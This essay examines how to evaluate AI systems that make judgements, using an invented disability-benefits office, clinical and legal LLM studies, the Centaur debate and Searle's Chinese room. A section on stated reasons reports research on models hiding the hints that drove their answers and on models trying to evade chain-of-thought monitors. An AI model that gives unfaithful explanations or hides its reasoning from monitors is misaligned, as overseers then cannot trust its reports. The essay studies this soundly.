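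A more direct test is to replace the experts with a model and count what changes. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) did this with documents from a German university hospital in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They tested six models that a hospital could run on its own computers, then replaced the experts on each kind of task with a model that had come close to them. The substitute gave a different rating from the experts in 57.2% of cases. When the task was to choose the better of two discharge summaries, it chose a different one 41.7% of the time. In letters to patients, it missed about 10% of the serious errors that experts had marked, and it kept the figure that low only by raising many false alarms.

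Many of the changed ratings were wrong in a consistent direction. The substitute tended to rate summaries as more succinct and more accurate, but less thorough, than the experts did. Averaging over more documents wouldn't remove such errors. In the comparisons, experts preferred the human-written discharge summary 84.6% of the time, and the substitute chose it 66.3% of the time. For all six models, swapping the order of the two summaries also changed the choice in 17% to 34% of pairs.

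Yet the usual agreement coefficients for the rating tasks looked respectable, between 0.62 and 0.87 on one set of documents. These coefficients count a rating that is one point off as nearly right. That is sensible for many purposes, but in an office that pays everyone who scores 4 or above, the difference between 3 and 4 determines whether someone is paid.

Pakull and colleagues also found that the models' ratings diverged most from the experts' where the experts agreed most. This is the opposite of the pattern in the invented office, where most disagreements were over borderline claims. The finding is partly due to their measure, which treats any departure from a unanimous rating as large but accepts a wider range of ratings when the experts are split. The average size of the models' errors fell a little as the experts' agreement rose. Even so, the office has to check clear claims as well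 as hard ones, because its machine may go wrong on either.

Detailed written rules for each criterion made the models' ratings worse, while a few worked examples improved the ratings of most models. An office that gives a model the scheme's manual might expect the opposite. Both clinical studies used models from 2025, and newer models may come closer to the experts.

### How consistent people are

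The low agreement among the Rwandan clinicians is not unusual. The same person may also decide the same case differently on another occasion, or because of something irrelevant. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the order of the evidence affected how judges and other legal professionals assessed criminal cases.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on language models and law, recounts the most famous example, a 2011 study of parole rulings by Danziger and colleagues. They reported that the share of favourable rulings fell steadily during a session and recovered after the judges had eaten. Critics replied that the cases didn't come up in random order, because prisoners without lawyers tended to appear towards the end of a session. Hunger may therefore explain much less of the pattern than the popular account suggests. A machine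 that matched those rulings perfectly would reproduce this undesirable pattern, whatever its cause.

Human inconsistency limits how well any machine can score against individual decisions. If two officers would decide a claim differently, a machine that always gives the best answer will still disagree with one of them. An office will underrate a good machine if it counts every disagreement as the machine's error, but it can't dismiss disagreements as human inconsistency without overrating a bad one. To tell machine errors from human inconsistency, the office needs a standard other than its officers' decisions.

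### Scoring against outcomes

In some fields, decisions can be scored against what later happens. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Nearly half of the comparisons showed little difference, and clinicians were clearly ahead in only eight.

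These formulas were far cruder than a modern classifier, and much of their advantage seems to have come from applying the same weights every time. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 by fitting formulas to the diagnoses that individual clinicians had made from a personality test. The formulas were usually slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's general approach without the lapses. This gives the contractor some support, because a machine that learned only from officers could make fewer mistakes than they do, although it would still repeat their systematic errors.

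Meehl also saw where a formula would fail. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg should overrule it. But Meehl and two colleagues argued in 1989 that people who are free to overrule a formula tend to see too many such exceptions. Neither point settles how well a language model would do, since it, unlike a formula, can read about the broken leg in a letter.

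The best-known modern comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court. The researchers trained a program on several hundred thousand past cases to predict that risk.

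Scoring the program was hard because only defendants whom judges had released could be observed returning to court or failing to. A jailed defendant might have behaved differently from a released defendant with the same age, charge and record, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the data. If judges use such information well, jailed defendants are riskier than the data suggest, and a program that proposes to release them will seem better than it is.

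Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, so that the outcomes were known, and had the program jail the riskiest of them until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge. They could then compare the program's choices with the stricter judge's without guessing what any jailed person would have done. The method works only for jailing more people than a lenient judge did, so it can't show what would happen if the program released someone whom every judge would jail.

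The headline estimates in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" cover the whole bail system and depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Under these assumptions, the program could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. These figures come from a simulation, and judges in an actual courtroom would have been free to ignore the program. The comparison also scores judges only on missed court dates, but a judge may knowingly release a mother at high risk of missing court because her children would otherwise go into care.

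For the benefits office, the problem of missing outcomes is worse, because it never learns who was entitled, even among the people it pays. A claimant who returns to work a year later may have been unable to work when he applied. Appeal rulings cover only people whom the office refused and who then appealed. People wrongly approved don't appeal, and the people least able to manage an appeal may include some of those with the strongest claims. A machine trained to avoid successful appeals might learn to refuse claimants who are unlikely to appeal.

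### Using an expert answer as the standard

When there is no real outcome to compare a machine's decision with, researchers usually compare it with an answer written by experts. In early 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, on descriptions of invented patients. Doctors had already used clinical guidelines to agree on how urgently each patient needed care. The service recommended less urgent care in just over half of the cases the doctors considered emergencies.

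This is still a comparison with human decisions, but with considered ones that several doctors reached from published guidelines. It also measures the most serious mistake separately, because a service could agree with doctors on most patients and still send home half of those who need an ambulance. The benefits office should likewise count wrong refusals separately from wrong approvals, since a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food.

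Experts can also compare finished answers without writing down a correct one. *Law Professors prefer AI* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which 16 American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions about contract law, a field in which many questions have more than one defensible answer. The professors then judged answers from colleagues and from a language model without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026).

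The researchers asked which answer was better, which made it possible for the model to beat the professors. If they had instead scored the model by how closely it matched the professors' answers, it could at best have equalled them. But this method risks favoring fluent prose, as in the comparisons of moral advice. Explaining contract law to a student is also quite different from deciding who wins a dispute.

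### Following the law and deciding like a judge

Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago show how far the two measures can diverge. In the first, reported in *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The materials varied in how sympathetically they described the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

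Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. Law students in the original experiment had responded the same way, while judges had shown the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They called GPT-4o a formalist judge, one who applies the rules and ignores everything else.

The second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a more ordinary problem that 61 federal judges had already faced. Two people from one state have a car accident in another, and the court must decide which state's law applies. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the experiment, explains that Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard and look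 for the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic.

According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the work, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. GPT-5 therefore agrees with a judge exactly when the judge follows the law, so scoring it by agreement with a randomly chosen judge would lower its score from 100% to about 52%.

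Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, and GPT-4.1 50%. GPT-4.1's score is almost the same as the human judges', but that doesn't show that it decides as they do, because a machine that chose at random between two states' laws would score about the same.

How bad the judges' 52% is depends on what counts as following the law. For South Dakota, the researchers treated the state where both parties lived as the only correct answer. But a standard like South Dakota's deliberately leaves judges some discretion, so a judge who chose the other state may have been avoiding a result she considered unfair. This defence is weaker for Wyoming, whose rule is fixed. Posner, whose 2026 lecture is the subject of the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, said that the judges also occasionally made factual or legal errors, which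 discretion does not excuse.

Posner and Saran nevertheless think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. Human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, and they differ in philosophy. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, single out this argument as one of the paper's main points. In his lecture, Posner noted that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

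A good judge does sometimes depart from a rule, but departures are valuable only in the right cases, and neither experiment shows that the judges chose the right ones. In the first, the judges responded to how sympathetic a war crimes defendant seemed, which is not an obvious reason to overturn a conviction. In the second, sympathy made no clear difference to the decisions of either the judges or GPT-5, so it can't explain why the judges departed from the law so often.

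Language models also differ in the legal advice they give. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract for a better offer if the other party would be fully compensated. With basic instructions, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A score therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested. If the contractor replaces his model with a newer one, the office will have to run its 1,000 claims again.

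### When likeness is a defect

The Chicago results matter for disability claims because benefit schemes contain both kinds of law. A requirement to apply within three months of stopping work is a rule like Wyoming's, while "unable to sustain regular employment" is a looser standard, more like South Dakota's. If officers ignore the deadline in half of all late claims, without any pattern, a machine that copied them would also fail to apply the rule. Under the looser standard, the officers' settled practice may have become part of what the words mean, and a machine that departed from it would treat new claimants differently from earlier ones with the same illness. Matching the officers' decisions is therefore quite valuable under that standard, even if their practice isn't perfect.

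Resembling people is a defect where people are biased, but a machine that differs from them isn't necessarily less biased. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested language models for two human tendencies, thinking that victims are more moral than other people and giving extra credit to prestige. It found modest gains in fairness overall, but the models showed the bias towards victims more strongly than people do, and results varied considerably between models and between runs of the same model. An office that bought a machine to avoid a prejudice among its officers would also have to check the machine for prejudices the officers don't have.

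With no outcome to score against, the office has to rely on its reviewers' judgment. Each reviewer should decide a claim alone before discussing it, without seeing what the officer or the machine decided, and the office should keep these first verdicts. Williams and colleagues kept only the ratings that clinicians gave after discussion, so they couldn't say how much the clinicians had originally disagreed. If reviewers split on a claim, it is better to report it separately than to count a decision as an error because a narrow majority disagreed with it.

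This could change the result of the invented trial. On the 20 clear claims where the officer and the machine disagreed, each was right ten times. They also disagreed on 100 borderline claims, where the reviewers sided with the officer 60 times and with the machine 40 times. This accounts for the officer's entire lead of 20 fewer errors. The reviewers are also most likely to have disagreed with each other on these borderline claims. If another panel had sided with the machine on ten more of them, the officer and the machine would have made 120 errors each.

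## Testing whether the machine decides for the right reasons

The reviewers found 130 errors in the machine's 1,000 decisions, but a count of errors doesn't show why the machine decided any claim as it did. The reason matters even when the decision is right, because a machine that refuses claims because the letters are short may decide wrongly once claimants write longer ones.

Researchers can investigate a machine's reasons by changing or removing parts of its input to see whether its decision depends on the information that ought to matter and on nothing else. At the benefits office, the scheme's criteria determine what ought to matter. The officers' habits are a less reliable guide, because some officers distrust letters from family doctors for no good reason. A machine without that prejudice would have less process likeness to those officers but better reasons for its decisions.

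### Altering one claim

Suppose the contractor's machine is a language model and has refused the warehouse worker whose illness comes and goes. His file contains an assessment made on a good day, a specialist's report and his own short letter. The office makes several copies of the file, each with one change, and runs the model on each copy 20 times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

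| Change to the file | What should happen | Grants in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| Different name | No change | 1 |
| Letter three times as long, with no new facts | No change | 14 |
| Employer's record of 70 days' sick leave added | More grants | 2 |

Eligibility for the scheme depends on whether someone can sustain regular employment. The sick leave is directly relevant to that, but it hardly affected the machine's decisions, while padding the letter reversed most of them. If the machine were a classifier, which gives the same probability every time it is run on the same case, the office could compare the probabilities instead of counting grants.

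One claim is not enough to show that the machine decides for the wrong reasons. The sick leave might not change the decision here because the rest of the evidence is weak, so the office should make the same changes to a few hundred files. It should also check that each change affects only what it is meant to. For example, a longer letter might also sound more distressed, and the machine might be responding to the distress.

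A more drastic test is for the office to delete everything that ought to matter, leaving only the date and the length of the letter. Officers approve 70% of claims, so a machine that approved every claim would agree with them 70% of the time. If the contractor's machine still agreed with them on 80% of claims, it would have to be using some pattern in the date or the length. This would show that the machine can use the pattern, but not how much it relies on it when it has the complete file.

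### Centaur and its ten million choices

Removal tests are central to a dispute among psychologists about a model called Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a single model that could predict what people do in any experiment that can be described in words. They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text, which gave them more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, further on this text. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and adjusted a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They penalised only errors in predicting people's choices, so the model was not trained to predict the wording of the instructions.

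Each text covered one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw, every choice and usually its result. When Centaur predicted someone's fiftieth choice, it could use the previous 49. Much of the later criticism concerns this access to earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored its predictions with a logarithmic penalty, averaged over people's choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the actual choice. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

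Centaur might be able to predict new people's choices in a familiar experiment just from how people usually behave in it, so Binz and colleagues also tested it on unfamiliar experiments. The first was a new version of the "two-step task", in which a player makes a choice that usually leads to a particular place, then makes another choice there that may bring a reward. Centaur had been trained on a version with spaceships and planets, and the new one had magic carpets instead. The second was a game with three options, while the similar games in the training data had either two options or more than three. The third used logical reasoning problems, a kind of experiment the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

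| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur won every comparison, but some wins are less impressive than others. In the three-option game, the specialised model used settings from a two-option game and did little better than a model that gave each option the same probability, which would score 1.10. In logical reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama but still didn't predict people well, as its score corresponds to a probability of only about 19% for the actual response.

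Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play some games by itself, using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. They considered this a much stronger test because the model could not simply follow a person's record. In one game it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, close enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of three points. In the two-step task, its simulated players differed in strategy much as people do. Some repeated whatever had just been rewarded, others considered where each first choice usually led, and others mixed the two. This is good evidence that Centaur learned more than the average person's behaviour, though it comes from only a few kinds of experiment.

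### Taking the instructions away

If Centaur predicts choices by understanding each experiment, its predictions should get much worse without the information needed to understand it. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. In one condition, they removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. In another, they removed everything except the participant's choices. In a third, they kept the trial descriptions but replaced the instructions with misleading ones.

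The misleading instructions told the model that it "must always output the character J" after the mark that precedes each recorded choice, whatever else the text said. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. That is slightly misleading, because Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct. If Centaur had followed the instructions, it would have predicted J every time and scored very badly.

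Centaur didn't follow the misleading instructions. With those instructions, and also with none, it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the choices, it outperformed them on two of the four. Its predictions were significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. They concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

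The results support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. A person who saw the trials but not the instructions could often work out what the game was, so good predictions without instructions are not surprising. It is also not obvious that a model should obey the misleading instruction. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the record shows a participant who keeps choosing letters other than J. A psychologist with that record would probably conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction. The result from the condition with only the choices is harder to explain away, because that condition leaves no task to understand.

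Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had already suggested that such predictions could come from people's earlier choices. These help predict the next choice because some people tend to repeat themselves and others to alternate. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat the specialised models without any description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the history of choices was removed. Much of its lead seems to come from that history. The comparison probably also favoured Centaur, because Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with a single group of settings for all the training participants, while Centaur could pick up an individual's habits from their earlier choices.

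Centaur may instead have performed poorly without a history because its training texts always included one, which made the input unfamiliar. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for an evaluator's failure to notice a side factor that prevents a model from showing an ability it has. Removal tests are especially prone to this mistake because they produce unusual inputs by design.

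*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) points out that each critique covered only four experiments and removed large blocks of text at once. The paper separates the information into the instructions, what the participant sees, past choices, and the results of those choices. A model might need only the past choices, or it might use the regular layout of the text to find where a choice belongs, without using the meaning of the surrounding words. Researchers must keep the layout and mask the content to detect this reliance on layout.

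The benefits office could run into the same problem if it tested its machine on an officer's decisions in the order she made them. An officer who has refused most recent claims may be strict or may be working through a batch of weak ones. Either way, the machine could predict her next refusal from the earlier ones without using anything in the claim. This would raise its agreement figure without showing how it would decide a claim presented alone, so the office should show the machine each claim without the earlier decisions.

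### Predicting people without thinking as they do

Other critics object that even perfect predictions would not show that Centaur works like a mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur's developers never tested it severely and that it has none of the basic limits of human thought. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers told Science, in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025), that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people commonly recall about seven, and could be made to produce reaction times of one millisecond. He concluded that nobody can trust it beyond its training data.

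These failures are serious for a theory of the human mind, because it should explain why people forget. The benefits office has less reason to worry about them, because a machine that remembered every page of a long medical file would be useful there, provided it gave each page the right weight.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, make the more general objection that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought. Established theories of cognition all rule out certain patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, or people remembering long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce either pattern if trained on such data, so its success with human data doesn't explain why people behave as they do. They also note that the human participants were not given the text versions of the experiments that Centaur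 received. Reacting to a flashing light is not quite the same task as reading a description of one.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring humanlike mechanisms from humanlike performance. They propose scoring a model on its mechanisms as well as its behaviour. An evaluator lists the mechanisms that a psychological theory requires, assigns them weights that add up to 1, and sums the weights of those the model has. This structural score makes up half of the total. A quarter depends on how many kinds of task the model can handle, and the last quarter on how closely it matches people in accuracy, errors and timing. A model with perfect marks for tasks and performance but none of the required mechanisms would score about 0.5 out of 1.

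The total therefore reflects the evaluator's choices of theory and weights, although Da Pelo and colleagues check how much other weights would change it. Their experiment is more direct evidence. They took five language models without Centaur's special training, gave them information about the two-step task, and tested them on 300 human decisions. Some of the models predicted the decisions about as well as Centaur, with no statistically significant difference. This suggests that a model can closely match human choices in this task without being trained on human choices, let alone using human mechanisms. But 300 decisions is a small sample, only as many as each participant made in one of the two-step datasets that Binz and colleagues used. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated the probabilities by asking each model for 150 answers at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical, which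 is a crude measure of its confidence.

Orr and colleagues praise the dataset and the ease of applying the method to new experiments, and none of the removal tests disproves Centaur's success with new participants. Ding told Live Science that he and Liu did not intend to deny Centaur's value, but to separate "performing well" from "performing well for the right reasons". Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, said that the critique didn't refute the wider programme but had shifted the burden of proof. This seems about right. Centaur is useful for predicting what people will choose in experiments, but we don't yet know how much of that success comes from using the task as people do.

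The researchers who built Centaur had not answered Live Science's questions when it published its article, and they don't appear to have published a reply to the critics since. They would have one good argument, which is that copying a person's last choice can't explain how Centaur reproduced the range of human strategies when it had only its own choices to build on. They would still need to show that it did so across many more experiments.

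### Judging news sites by name

Centaur predicts what people choose, while the contractor's machine has to evaluate a case itself. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to the machine's. The researchers gave six language models the home-page text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, whose staff assess sites against written standards such as accuracy and openness about ownership.

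The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did less well on reliable sites, about a third of which GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called unreliable. The models were also more likely to misjudge a reliable site if it leaned to the political right. For 916 of the sites, Loru and colleagues could compare the models with another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, which has a middle category between high and low credibility. The models were often more than 90% accurate on sites with high or low credibility. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the sites in the middle category unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more evenly split.

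Loru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models depend on clear textual cues and perform poorly without them. They may be right, but the models had to answer "reliable" or "unreliable", and neither is correct for a site of medium credibility. The finding shows at least that, as in the office's trial, high agreement on clear cases is weak evidence of agreement on borderline ones.

Loru and colleagues then withheld the home page and gave the models only the site's web address. They scored the answers with F1, which reaches 1 only if a model finds every site in a category and includes no others. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could evidently do most of the task without reading the site, presumably because their training data included information about many of these outlets.

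An outlet's reputation is sometimes a good reason to judge it reliable or unreliable. Most people could judge a famous newspaper without reading today's front page. But reputation is no help with a site that opened last month, and it can mislead if an old site has changed hands. It would be an even worse reason to decide a disability claim. A machine that linked a doctor's name with claims that usually succeed might score well on the archive without weighing anything about the patient.

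To compare the models' criteria with people's, Loru and colleagues asked 50 Italians without expert training to assess news sites. Each participant chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the home page and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. A system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. Participants and the system both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the system favoured transparency about who owned the site, which people rarely chose. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

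The system and the participants both assessed 27 sites. Of those the participants considered reliable, the system rated 77% unreliable. The system was too harsh by NewsGuard's standards, but the participants did no better, since they were about as likely to call an unreliable site reliable as a reliable one. The system also emphasized ownership, as professional fact-checkers do, so its stated criteria were arguably better than the participants' by an expert standard. The fact that a machine weighs different things than ordinary people do is therefore a weak objection to it.

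Loru and colleagues' main objection is that a model's emphasis on accuracy reflects associations between words, whereas people who put accuracy first probably intend to understand and check the content. They call the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces verification "epistemia". A refusal letter would be an example if it said that the evidence "does not establish a sustained limitation" when the evidence had never been compared with the criteria. An officer who accepted the letter would believe that the office knew something about the claimant that nobody had checked.

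The experiment shows that models can give plausible verdicts without the evidence, which is the condition for epistemia, but not that they ignore the evidence when they have it. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the models' methods indirectly, partly from keywords the models gave to explain their ratings. The models were also small or fairly old, most of them from 2024, and newer systems often search for sources before answering. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on current models before applying its error rates to them. Removing the evidence and checking whether the verdict changes would still be a good test of any model.

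### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Asking the machine for its reasons would be much easier than altering hundreds of files. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In Chappidi and colleagues' radiology test, GPT-4o used the same small defect to defend opposite verdicts, which already cast doubt on whether models' stated reasons are faithful.

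Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so the model's written reasoning should have mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than its faithful ones, so a detailed explanation isn't a sign of a faithful one.

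Hints are artificial, but Arcuschin and colleagues found similar failures without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was greater than another and, separately, whether the second was greater than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. By their measure, GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of question pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on 0.04%. The difference suggests better models contradict themselves less, at least on simple factual comparisons.

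Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). A model can adopt a hint without any intermediate steps, but if a task is too complex to do in one go, the model has to write down some of the steps, where a reader can check them. In their experiments, models needed considerable help to hide what they were doing on such tasks.

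So the benefits office may learn quite a lot from the machine's reasoning about how the machine combined three medical reports with a complicated rule. It would learn less about a bias against short letters, which needs no step-by-step reasoning and could affect the result without appearing in the explanation.

People's explanations have a similar weakness. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead give a reason that seems plausible, which may happen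 to be the real one.

This doesn't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. People choosing between identical stockings have no sensible reason to report, whereas an officer who refuses a claim because it missed a deadline probably knows why she refused it. The stockings experiment is more relevant to borderline claims, where an officer may have several respectable reasons to give and no way to tell whether the shortness of the letter also influenced her.

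The comparison removes one argument against machines, since an office can't demand perfect self-knowledge from software when its own officers lack it. But an officer's explanation comes with other evidence, because her colleagues know how she has handled similar cases and the office can hold her to her stated reason in the next one. The machine is easier to test in one way. The office can give it the same claim 20 times with one fact changed, and it need not remember the earlier versions, while an officer would soon notice the repetition.

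The office can therefore use the machine's stated reasons to decide what to test. If the warehouse worker's refusal letter gives the medical assessment as the reason, the office can replace that assessment with one made on one of his bad days and run the claim again several times. If the machine still refuses him about as often, and still cites the assessment, the letter did not give the real reason.

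## Whether a decision without understanding is a judgement

Suppose the contractor retrains his machine until it passes these tests, so that padding the warehouse worker's letter no longer changes the decision but adding the record of his 70 days' sick leave does. Someone at the benefits office might still object that the machine doesn't know what illness is, so it can't have judged the worker's claim. More tests of the same kind won't settle this, because someone who objects this way may accept that every decision is correct.

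Judging a claim means weighing it, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without understanding it. Understanding involves at least grasping the case well enough to keep deciding correctly when the facts, wording or instructions change. Philosophers dispute whether it also requires consciousness, a body, or caring about the result.

### Searle's Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had programs that could answer questions about simple stories. Given a story about a man who gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail. The program relied on a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that it literally understood the story, and the philosopher John Searle argued against this claim in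 *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside give him two more batches, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands back symbols, without knowing that the three batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are the answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and the only difference he notices is that he understands those.

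The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, there is a program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Running the right program is therefore not enough for understanding.

Searle explained the result by saying that programs deal only with the shapes of symbols, and that no amount of matching shapes produces meaning. He accepted that machines can think, because he considered the brain a machine. He thought that brains produce understanding through their biology, and that anything else that understood would need equivalent causal powers.

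A modern language model is still a program, even though nobody writes scripts for it, so Searle's argument applies to it as much as to Schank's program. In principle, a person could run one by hand. Llama 3.1 70B, the model underneath Centaur, needs roughly two arithmetic operations for each of its 70 billion parameters to produce one short piece of text. At one operation per second, that would take about 4,400 years. This scale is a reason to be wary of intuitions about a man shuffling papers, though it doesn't refute Searle.

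In what became known as the systems reply, researchers at Berkeley said that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. After all, no single neuron understands English. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know which Chinese word means hamburger.

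Even if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, something in him might. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compared the man to Mr Hyde and the process in his head to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll might, if he meets the other conditions for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument by David Cole, who imagined people outside asking in Chinese how tall the speaker is and what he had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't give Searle's height or his breakfast, and his memories and opinions wouldn't influence them. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence that nobody does.

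Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply credit the system with understanding only because it gives the right answers, when the dispute is about whether right answers are enough to show understanding. His complaint is fair, because the reply shows only that he hasn't proved there is no understanding in the room.

Supporters of the robot reply concede that a program shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They propose putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it can learn the word as a child would, by seeing and handling hamburgers. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot, following the program's rules. The camera's output would reach him as more symbols, and he might move the robot's arms without knowing it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this proved only that a man following rules inside a robot's head is the wrong kind of link between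 symbols and the world. He thought other links might be right, but admitted that nobody knew which.

Searle also pointed out that the robot reply abandons the claim that a program alone is enough. That matters less to a buyer than to a philosopher, because the office would never use a program alone. It would connect the machine to medical records, perhaps to video of assessments, and to the outcome of each decision. It is still an open question whether these connections would give the machine's words meaning.

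People who cite the Chinese room against AI often overlook Searle's stipulation that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the benefits office used such a room to decide claims written in Chinese, his argument would give it no reason to expect wrong refusals. Someone who worries that a machine without understanding will make strange mistakes therefore needs separate evidence that it does.

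### Dreyfus on skill and Weizenbaum on what computers should not decide

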